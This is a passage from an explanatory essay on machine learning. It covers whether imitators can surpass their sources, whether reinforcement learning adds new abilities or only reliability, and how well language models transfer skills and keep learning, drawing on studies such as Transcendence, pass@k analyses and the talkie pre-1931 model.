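| Abbeel and Ng's method | Yes | Yes, in a simulator | No, only a comparison with the demonstrator's overall results |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Often a single score per attempt |
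| On-policy distillation | Usually beforehand | Yes | A grade for every token |

None of them includes the progression from hems to cutting. Engineers can add one by starting with easier problems, but good performance leads to harder problems only if they set up the training that way.

All the methods can transmit skills that nobody has put into words, because they use behaviour or grades instead of explanations. Thinking Machines contrasts scientific results, which are hard to find but fairly easy to teach in words, with sports, which people can learn only by practising. Polanyi would have disagreed about science, because he thought students learned much of how to do research by working beside a scientist. On-policy distillation doesn't depend on who is right, since the teacher never explains anything.

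### Predicting what the writer saw

Apprentices sometimes become better than their masters. In *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an imitator can also surpass the people it imitates, even though it is trained only to be more like them. They imagine a medical report in which a patient becomes confused and starts to tremble on the third day in hospital. The model has to predict the word that follows "found to be" in a sentence about the level of ammonia in the patient's blood.

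The model has to predict the laboratory's result, which is harder than writing it down, as the doctor did. Suppose that 70% of such reports say "elevated" and 30% say "normal". A model that predicts from those frequencies alone has an average loss of 0.61. A model that uses the rest of the report to assign 90% probability to one result, and is right 90% of the time, has an average loss of about 0.33. Training therefore favours weights that capture some medicine over weights that capture only the style of medical reports.

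This is a good argument that the writer's ability doesn't limit the predictor's. It doesn't show how capable a particular model will become, because some of the improvement may come from superficial clues. For example, doctors may be more likely to mention ammonia when it is high, and a model can learn that without learning anything about the liver. The ability may also be hard to elicit. A model that continues a doctor's written diagnosis has to predict what the doctor would say, including the usual mistakes. To get its best guess about the patient, one may have to ask it to predict the laboratory result instead.

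Yudkowsky and Soares also mention AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the best human Go players without studying any human games, but that program did not learn by imitation.

### Better than a thousand bad chess players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an imitator could beat everyone it had learned from. They trained small networks on online chess games recorded as lists of moves, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. One network trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, and two others trained on games between players rated up to 1,300 and 1,500. They then rated each network by its results in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

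The first two networks reached ratings of around 1,500, but the third did no better than its limit. A player rated 1,500 should score about 95% against one rated 1,000, so the first network had become far better than any player in its training data.

The improvement depended on the temperature, which developers can set when a network produces output as well as during distillation. Near zero, the network almost always picks its most probable option. Suppose that 40% of weak players find the best move in some position, while the rest divide evenly between six bad ones. A perfect imitator will also play the best move 40% of the time if the temperature isn't lowered, but almost every time if it is near zero. In effect, the players vote, and the best move wins because their mistakes are split among the other six. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a perfect imitator that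 doesn't lower the temperature can't beat the best of its sources, because its average result is the average of theirs.

The lower temperature raised the first network's share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, presumably ones where a weak player might make a losing mistake.

Voting works only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, the network will make it every time and do worse than they did. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the 1,500 group, and think this is why the third network didn't improve. Stronger players may share more of their remaining mistakes.

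Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once in the data, so the network can't just have counted which moves players chose in each position. It must have learned enough about chess to estimate what many players would do in a position that none of them had faced. That skill is transferable by the test of new cases, and no single player in the data had it to the same degree.

But the network doesn't need any new ideas to do this, because in the example 40% of the players already knew the best move. Zhang and colleagues say their results are evidence that a model can remove errors, but not that it can find solutions beyond human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. It can draw on different experts for different subjects, as a model trained on the writings of chemists and historians might answer questions on both.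 It can also combine what they know, for example by using a chemist's knowledge of inks to date a historian's manuscript. The paper's framework doesn't cover discovering skills that none of the sources had.

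## Does practice on one kind of task improve performance on others?

The networks that outplayed the chess players they learned from could only play chess. Much of the reinforcement learning for language models uses problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming, but companies hope this practice will also help the models with work that a computer can't check.

### Two students of programming

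In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models did far better on tests than their economic impact would suggest (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). His example was a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces another bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the old one.

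Sutskever had two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, or the cause may be the people who choose the training tasks. Pretraining uses all the text available, but engineers have to decide what to include in reinforcement learning, and he suspected that they take their ideas from the tests they want the next model to pass. If models also generalise poorly, training on such tasks would raise their scores without improving much else.

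Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the 100-hour student would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the 10,000-hour student, but even more so, because engineers collect every competition problem there is and then generate more.

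The story doesn't show that the extra 9,900 hours did any harm. Anyone who gets that good in 100 hours must have been talented or well prepared, and would probably have had a good career anyway. To find out what the long practice did, we would need to know how well the student who did it would have programmed without it. The story does fit Chollet's view that a high score is stronger evidence of an ability to learn when it took little practice.

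Patel asked what the 100-hour student had been doing beforehand. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", a quality he had noticed in a fellow undergraduate but did not explain. Patel then suggested that pretraining might amount to 10,000 hours of free practice, since the text already contains the practice material. Sutskever replied, "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training."

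Patel offered two candidates, childhood and evolution, and Sutskever saw some likeness in both. But a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, yet somehow knows it more deeply. Evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but Sutskever doubted that it explains why they learn mathematics and programming so quickly, because these skills are too recent. He thinks people may simply have a better way of learning. Even so, psychologists have found that practice on one task does little for people's performance on very different ones, so the 100-hour student's practice probably doesn't explain her career.

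### Reliability or new ability?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds, even on the kind of problem a model has practised. Some think models learn to solve problems they couldn't solve before. Others think models only become more reliable at finding solutions they could already find on a lucky try.

The usual way to test this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

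pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The pass@k for a whole test is the average pass@k of its problems.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 at the same time. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@100 is almost 100%. After training, it solves eight of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 has risen to 72%, but its pass@100 has fallen to 80%.

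Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 mathematics problems and kept back 821 similar ones:

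| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model is much better than the untrained one when each gets one attempt, but slightly worse when each gets 256, even on the problems it practised. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then used it, does not take a model's reasoning beyond that of the model it started from. But in their other results, a few of the six versions of reinforcement learning they tried slightly beat the untrained model at 256 attempts.

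The table is also some evidence for Sutskever's comparison. The first 150 steps raised the single-attempt score by 16.2 percentage points on the practised problems and 14.9 on the new ones, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. The next 300 steps added another 16.4 points on the practised problems but only 3.2 on the new ones, so most of this improvement did not carry over.

Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Answers on the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would solve about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems. The untrained model had answered seven of these correctly, with valid reasoning for at least five, and the trained model had answered six, with valid reasoning for four. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming, where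 a solution must pass a series of tests and guessing is of little use.

Later work has reproduced the result on a small scale. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a newer Qwen model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

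The training procedure helps to explain this. A model learns from its own attempts, so training can't reinforce a solution the model never produces. In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is only about an 8% chance that any will be right. GRPO, a common version of the method, compares each attempt's score with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from eight failures. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) builds a theory on this point. Without outside help, such as a teacher's solutions, the training mainly changes how often a model produces what it was already producing.

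But one success in 256 attempts is weak evidence that a model could "already" solve a problem. A beginner at darts sometimes hits the bullseye, and nobody concludes that practice taught the champion nothing. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that, with an astronomical number of attempts, picking tokens at random would eventually produce any solution. A rare success is also of little practical use to someone who can't recognise it among 255 failures, so for that user reliability is a large part of the skill.

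### Why the results conflict

Other researchers found that reinforcement learning did extend what a model could solve. In the best-known example, a 2025 study called ProRL, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) looked for the cause of the disagreement by controlling all of their models' training data. They trained small networks, with 100 million weights, on artificial story problems, such as how many animals live in each part of a zoo. Pretraining covered problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

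On problems of the length used in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. But when the networks practised problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could already solve occasionally, their pass@128 rose both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost never solved. Starting with the very long problems did not have this benefit. Reinforcement learning seems to add ability when the practice problems are just beyond what the model can solve reliably, but not when they are much easier or much harder.

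Reinforcement learning also needed a starting point from pretraining. In another experiment, pretraining included long problems in one kind of story but only two-step problems in a second kind. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0.1% or less of pretraining, the networks failed to learn longer problems of that kind. With 1%, they learned to solve even the longest ones.

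These were tiny networks working on one type of puzzle, but two studies of language models fit the explanation. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the same model had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights and, in *Ring-Zero*, describe an early phase of "discovery" followed by a long phase of "sharpening". Some of the researchers work for Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and they were assessing their own model.

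Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) think, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, that a falling pass@256 has misled people. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. More practice can't raise that figure, but it may make the model rely on a few methods and lose its chance of solving other problems. If the model becomes able to solve 10 new problems but unable to solve 20 others, its average pass@256 falls despite the new successes.

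They followed a Qwen model through training and found this kind of turnover. Some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which in effect makes the failed answers less likely, raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the untrained model's.

Chance probably accounts for some of the turnover. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so a single later success doesn't show that it has learned anything. The experiment with selected problems is better evidence because it raised the average.

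Chen and colleagues also found that long practice had little benefit. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, the model's pass@1 on two other collections rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. So the 10,000-hour student may have lost something, mainly her ability to find unusual solutions.

### Practising the parts and the whole

A model may learn two skills separately and still fail when a problem needs both. *OMEGA* (2025) describes tests in which models practised pairs of mathematical skills. The models often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed only one of the skills, but the improvement from practice did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

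Practising combinations works better. The researchers behind *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. They then tested the models on chains of three, which were not in the training:

| Model size (weights) | Practised single problems | Practised chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
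| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Both columns show models after reinforcement learning, so the difference comes from the chains and not just from having practised.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports similar transfer in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and find solutions with a structure they had not practised. They remained weak at calculations nested towards the right, such as 20 − (12 ÷ (1 + 2)). Testing them only on an average mix of problems would have missed that weakness.

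### New rules for an old game

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) measured how models perform when a task's rules change. In one task, a model gets four playing cards and must make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For example, with a queen and three twos, the old answer is 10 × 2 + 2 + 2. Under the new rule, the same method gives 12 × 2 + 2 + 2 = 28, so the model needs a different answer, such as 12 × 2 + 2 − 2.

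The other task was finding the way through city streets. A model that had trained with compass directions had to use "left" and "right" instead. The researchers also changed the pictures, by switching from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities. They started every run from the same Llama model with 11 billion weights, which had already had some fine-tuning on the task:

| Task and change | Before further training | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
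|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in words, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as pictures, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Cards shown as pictures, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Streets described in words, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets shown as pictures, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Streets shown as pictures, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

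The figures for new directions show the share of correct steps. In every row, reinforcement learning improved performance and fine-tuning reduced it.

In the fourth row, reinforcement learning raised the model's navigation score by 11 percentage points, and fine-tuning lowered it by nearly 80. Without the scores before further training, the resulting gap of about 90 points would seem to come entirely from reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model had presumably got so used to answering "north" that it no longer answered "left", much as the habit of carrying at ten interferes with arithmetic in base nine.

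Even the smaller gains depended on the training conditions. In the card game, a checking program flagged the model's wrong answers and let it try again. Reinforcement learning added about six points under the new rule with ten rounds of checking, but only half a point with one. Reinforcement learning failed on a Llama model without the initial fine-tuning, because the checker could not score that model's rambling answers. It also could not restore the performance of a model that had already had too much fine-tuning.

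The title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) is therefore too sweeping. The choice of examples may matter as much as the method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Changing the value of a queen tests near transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether training in mathematics helps with other subjects. They first compared more than 20 existing models and found that gains carried over more consistently in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained by fine-tuning. But the models also differed in size, design and training data.

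The researchers therefore took one pretrained Qwen model with 14 billion weights and trained copies of it on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by fine-tuning on a larger model's detailed solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with only the final answers as a guide. These are their average scores:

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
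|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

"Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medicine, and "other language tasks" include following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The paper reports an average score of 60.0% on other reasoning for reinforcement learning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.

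Much of the apparently large benefit of mathematics practice to other reasoning comes from one planning test. On that test, the untrained model scored 10.7%, the fine-tuned copy 68.6% and the reinforcement-learning copy 65.4%. Without it, fine-tuning raised the average score for other reasoning by only about one point, and reinforcement learning raised it by nine to ten.

Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught either copy so much about planning. The untrained model may have been able to plan but not to work through a question and give its answer in the expected form, which either kind of training would teach. Firestone's distinction between performance and competence applies here too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* gives this explanation some support, reporting that formatting changed first and reasoning improved more slowly.

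As with addition, comparing the trained model with an untrained copy is not enough. Another copy could be trained for just as long on questions with the same layout but no mathematics, such as putting words in alphabetical order. If its planning score also rose to 65%, the improvement would not be due to the mathematics.

Huan and colleagues also summarise transfer in an index, which divides the average relative improvement on other tests by the average relative improvement in mathematics. The index can be misleading when the improvement in mathematics is small. A second fine-tuned copy, trained on shorter solutions, gained less than five points in mathematics. But its index for other reasoning was +741.5, again because of the planning test, compared with +79.6 for reinforcement learning.

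The damage from fine-tuning is easier to explain. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned copy's reply differed from the original model's predictions at 158 tokens, compared with 14 for the reinforcement-learning copy. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in a long mathematical solution. Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it has written itself, which may make it less likely to disturb habits unrelated to mathematics.

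In both studies, the model that had copied solutions was the narrower one, which doesn't fit Sutskever's suggestion that reinforcement learning makes models narrow. But the companies he was talking about use far more reinforcement learning than these researchers did, and a small amount of practice may broaden a model while a very large amount narrows it.

### The best Go player in the world

The clearest evidence that practice can produce new ability is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. It started with random moves and the rules of the game, and became superhuman by playing against itself. The random player had no existing skill that practice could merely have made more reliable. With about 250 legal moves per turn, its chance of playing one particular sequence of 100 good moves was around 1 in 10²⁴⁰.

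Yue and colleagues suggest why language models behave differently. There are vastly more possible texts than possible Go games, so a language model could never find a correct proof by starting from random tokens. Pretraining makes the search possible by making the model more likely to produce sensible text. It also limits the search, because attempts far from the training text are usually nonsense and get no reward. A program that plays against itself has another advantage, which is that its opponent is always about as good as it is. This keeps the practice at the difficulty that Zhang, Neubig and Yue found worked best.

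None of AlphaGo Zero's skill carried over to another game. Its network takes Go positions as input and outputs Go moves, so it can't process a chess position. DeepMind later used much the same training procedure for chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a new network from scratch for each, so the chess network gained nothing from the games of Go. Superhuman performance on one task is therefore no evidence of transfer to another.

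### Better at everything, or trained on everything?

The best models of 2026 are much broader than that. They have improved at mathematics, physics, programming, unfamiliar puzzles and more. This may be because practice in one subject helps with the rest, or because developers have added practice in each subject. A pupil who takes lessons in 40 subjects and gets good marks in all of them hasn't shown that lessons in one subject helped with another.

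Sutskever told Patel he had heard that all the companies have teams that create new tasks for reinforcement learning, which is some reason to think that developers add many tasks. Patel saw two ways to respond to a model that wins programming competitions but lacks judgement about ordinary code. Developers can train it on a wider range of tasks, or look for a way of learning in which practice on one task improves performance on the others. Either approach would produce a model that does better on many tests.

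Scores that rise together can't distinguish these explanations, because a developer may add tasks in every subject at once. Larger or better pretraining could also raise them all. The developer could find out by leaving one subject out of reinforcement learning:

share due to transfer = (score with every other subject − score before) / (score with every subject − score before)

Suppose a model answers 30% of contract law questions correctly before reinforcement learning. A copy that practises everything except law gets 45%, and a copy that practises law as well gets 60%. Practice on other subjects alone then produced 15 of the 30 points gained, or half of the improvement. The model would need to know the answer format beforehand, or this calculation would count learning the format as transfer. The result would also depend on what counts as law, since insurance policies are contracts and practice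 at reading them might help for that reason.

Retraining a large model for every subject would cost too much, but a developer could retrain a small one, or leave only a few chosen subjects out of the training. Outsiders can't do this, because they don't control the training and usually don't know what it contained. They could instead write a private test of a skill that has never been a popular benchmark, and give it to several generations of models. If scores on it rose as fast as scores on well-known tests of similar difficulty, that would count against Sutskever's suspicion that engineers train for the tests. This result would not show whether the improvement came from reinforcement learning or pretraining.

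Researchers could also invent a task and measure how many examples each generation of models needs to learn it. If later generations needed fewer, that would show the training had made new skills easier to acquire, even if no model could do the task at first.

A company that wants help with ordinary programming has little reason to care which explanation is right, because developers will train models on that anyway. The answer matters most for work that nobody has turned into a training task.

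## Can a trained system learn a skill that its training did not contain?

People usually learn unfamiliar work on the job. In a 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Dwarkesh Patel used the saxophone to explain why language models can't. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening to the result and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No pupil learns to play this way, even though the notes get longer and better.

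Each pupil stands for a new conversation with the same model. Because the model's weights are frozen, a user can improve only the prompt. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, which he found impressive, but it did not improve. His human editors kept getting better because they noticed small things about the job and the audience.

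The comparison relies on a skill for which written notes are nearly useless, and Polanyi's cyclists couldn't have written helpful ones either. But someone who tidies transcripts can leave the note "cut the false starts and keep the jokes", and the next person will do a better job. A model also starts every conversation with everything it learned in training, so it is more like a professional clarinettist picking up a saxophone than a beginner.

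A model can also make many attempts within one conversation. Patel noticed this when he wrote essays with a model. Its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them and showed it his versions, its suggestions became good. This improvement, an example of in-context learning, disappeared when the session ended. Saving a summary helped only partly. The programming tool Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

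Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who later analysed Kimi K3's answers, replied in a comment that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considers these differences of degree. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's transcript problem, and that companies hadn't made this easy for customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that saved notes and small trained add-ons could teach a model one person's preferences, though they wouldn't change it radically.

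Patel gave even odds that by 2032 a model would learn office work on the job as quickly as a person does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that companies were paying for training tasks that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that this approach would have no future if the companies were close to a system that learns like a person. The spending is some evidence that they don't expect such a system soon, but employers also pay extra for experienced accountants even though a graduate could learn the job.

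### Imitating a learner

In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a more theoretical argument that a system can't learn how to keep learning by imitating something that keeps learning. His example is a deep Q network, a program that learns Atari games by changing its weights in response to its results. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trains on a record of such a program playing Breakout, from its first random moves through a million steps of improvement. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by repeatedly predicting the next move. Byrnes expects it to imitate the play it has seen, but not to go on improving for another ten million moves, as the original program might.

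The original program improves because its weights change. The imitator's weights are frozen, so it could keep improving only by using its activations to reproduce what millions of weight changes do to a different network. Byrnes accepts that an imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by searching through every possible learning procedure for the one that fits the record. Real training searches only among the functions a transformer can compute.

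Byrnes applies the same argument to people. A model may be able to imitate Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that is new to him, because it has trained on text by people at both stages. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of study in a way that would also work for a field missing from its training.

Some researchers say they have trained networks to do something like this, using records of other programs learning. Byrnes thinks they have confused learning a game with learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a monster in a video game may beat it in five minutes, because she has already seen its weak spot. An imitator that improves faster than its teacher might likewise be using what the teacher already discovered. Better evidence would be an imitator that found strategies its teacher never used in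 the training records. When a reader offered a graph as an example, Byrnes pointed out that the teacher had probably kept improving after the point where the graph stopped, and the reader agreed.

Imitation does seem able to teach a simple learning rule. In an informal experiment, another reader reported training a small network on records of a program that works out which of several slot machines pays best. The records were 50 steps long, but the network was still learning at step 100. The rule mostly involves keeping a count and an average for each machine. Byrnes is concerned with learning that builds new ideas on top of other new ideas, which requires much more than that.

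### Textbooks for a subject that never existed

Byrnes's other thought experiment removes linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) from a model's training data, along with everything that depends on it. The model then gets a stack of linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes strongly predicts that it couldn't answer difficult questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further, but nobody has tried the experiment.

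His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix A, for example, is a nonzero vector v that satisfies

A v = λ v

where λ is a number. To make sense of this, a reader has to know what a matrix is and how it multiplies a vector. A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. If it takes more steps in a row to work out what a page means than the model has layers, the model can't finish before it has to produce the next token. A student finds the page just as baffling at first, but her brain changes as she studies, and after a few weeks she no longer has to work out what "matrix" means. The frozen model has to work it out again for every token.

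One commenter replied that a model can write down its conclusions and read them back. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 100,000 steps in a row. The commenter suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its early layers can use quickly, and to try another explanation when one isn't working.

Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material. The books already contain the best explanations their authors could write, and he doesn't believe any text could make eigenvectors clear to this model within a single pass through its layers. A student who could send her notes back in time to herself would still need weeks to learn the subject from them.

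The commenter also argued that stored activations could do the job of updated weights. A model keeps some of the activations for each token in its prompt to avoid recomputing them. After it has written a good explanation of matrices, those activations might hold the concept in a form it can use. But information from a late layer can reach the earlier layers at a later token only through the text the model writes, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 16 bits (log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6). The commenter accepted this limit but thought a well-trained model might manage anyway.

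Both positions are conjectures about how many steps a new concept requires and how much good notes can reduce that number. Byrnes points to the billions of dollars that companies spend on pretraining data, and to reports that models fall back on familiar ideas when someone is doing very original work. This evidence fits his view, but it would also fit a model that can learn new concepts from its prompt slowly and unreliably. By the end of the exchange, the commenter was a little less confident that useful notes could exist for a near-future model, but still found it plausible. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning a whole new subject of this kind, because the necessary mathematics and programming are already in the training data.

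If Byrnes is right about the layers, the problem applies to every training method, not just imitation, because, as another reader pointed out, a frozen transformer has the same number of layers however its makers trained it. Byrnes does believe that reinforcement learning can't teach a frozen model to keep learning either.

An actual experiment would need carefully chosen questions. A model could multiply two matrices by following the textbook's procedure, and it might get the right answer without anything Byrnes would call understanding. He allows for this, because a model with enough room to write can in principle carry out any written procedure. Asking for a proof that isn't in the books would be a better test.

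### Learning after training

If frozen weights are the obstacle, engineers can unfreeze them. They have been reluctant to do this partly because training a network on a new task can ruin its performance on earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic interference. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that this is now less of a problem than it once seemed, because large pretrained networks forget much less than the small networks in earlier experiments. Otherwise, developers couldn't train a language model in several very different stages.

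Lampinen thinks language models are weaker at using what they have learned to learn the next thing. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster. Models have trained on far more tasks, but they still can't learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as one might hope.

He describes several ways to carry knowledge from one conversation to another:

| Method | What the system keeps | Do the model's own weights change? |
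|---|---|---|
| Notes | Text that goes back into a later prompt | No |
| Retrieval | Documents that software looks up when they seem relevant | No |
| Compressed activations | Stored numbers that replace a long document | No |
| Context distillation | The ability to answer without a prompt as if it were still there | Yes |

Another method, called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of weights W, the model uses

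W′ = W + B A

where B and A are two much thinner grids. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has only eight columns and A only eight rows, they contain 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI described a second network that takes in a document and produces such an addition immediately, with no separate fine-tuning run. The software company Cursor has gone further and updated a model's weights from its users' programming sessions as often as every five hours.

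When a reader mentioned Sakana's method, Byrnes replied that by continual learning he meant the way a person changes over 20 years in a career, or a Go program changes over a million games, which Sakana's method was not. His standard is much higher than the one Patel's editors had to meet. An add-on that remembered which jokes to keep would satisfy Patel's immediate need but have no bearing on Byrnes's prediction.

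Byrnes counts repeated updates to the weights as continual learning, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could use them to invent useful concepts and train those concepts into themselves. A reader thought a recent system that made progress in mathematics was evidence that they could. Byrnes replied that the system relied on the proof checker Lean to identify correct proofs, while people did mathematics for centuries without a proof checker. But a reliable checker explains only how the system selected proofs, and someone would still have to examine them to find out whether they contained new concepts. Byrnes left the question open until more time had passed.

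### Python for a reader from 1930

The experiment most similar to the linear algebra one is in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). The researchers trained a language model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. There were no digital computers then, so the model should know nothing about programming. The researchers put a few functions written in Python, a modern programming language, in the prompt and asked for new ones. They allowed 100 attempts at each problem in a standard test.

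All the correct solutions were either single lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt included a function that moves each letter of a word five places along the alphabet, so that "cab" becomes "hfg". The model had to write the function that recovers the original word. It copied the example and changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which was correct.

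Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but people have used ciphers of this kind since Roman times, so only the notation was new to the model. Luck is also a more likely explanation because the model had 100 attempts. If a model copied the example and made the right change in 1% of attempts, it would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Success on the first attempt with many different pairs of functions would be much more convincing.

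The researchers also trained a "modern twin", a network of the same design trained with the same amount of computation on text from the web. Models trained on the web did far better at Python, as one would expect given how much code the web contains. The models trained on old text improved slowly but steadily with size. Talkie also trailed its twin on ordinary tests, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference.

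Poor transcription may explain some of the rest, because the old text came from scanned pages and standard software misread many of the words. In a separate experiment, models trained on such text learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The twin's text therefore differs from talkie's in quality as well as date. Training a third model on the modern web with all the code removed would show more clearly how much the missing code matters.

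Some later text also got into the training data, perhaps through wrong dates or modern introductions to old books. The 13-billion-weight model can give a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This undermines the researchers' description of such models as free of contamination "by construction", though it doesn't show that the training data contained any Python. The team also introduced a modern influence into the conversational version by using Claude to grade its replies and generate practice conversations.

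The results so far look like what Byrnes would predict. But talkie is very small by current standards, and the commenter's argument depended on a kind of training it has not had, the extensive reinforcement learning that teaches newer models to work through a problem in writing. A few Python functions are also much less help than a stack of textbooks.

Mathematicians knew linear algebra by 1930, so talkie can't test Byrnes's example. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines would be a good substitute. Researchers could put it in the prompt with some lessons and ask talkie to design a machine that the text doesn't describe. They would also need to give the modern twin the same task. If the twin failed too, despite having trained on modern text about Turing's work, the models would probably be too small.

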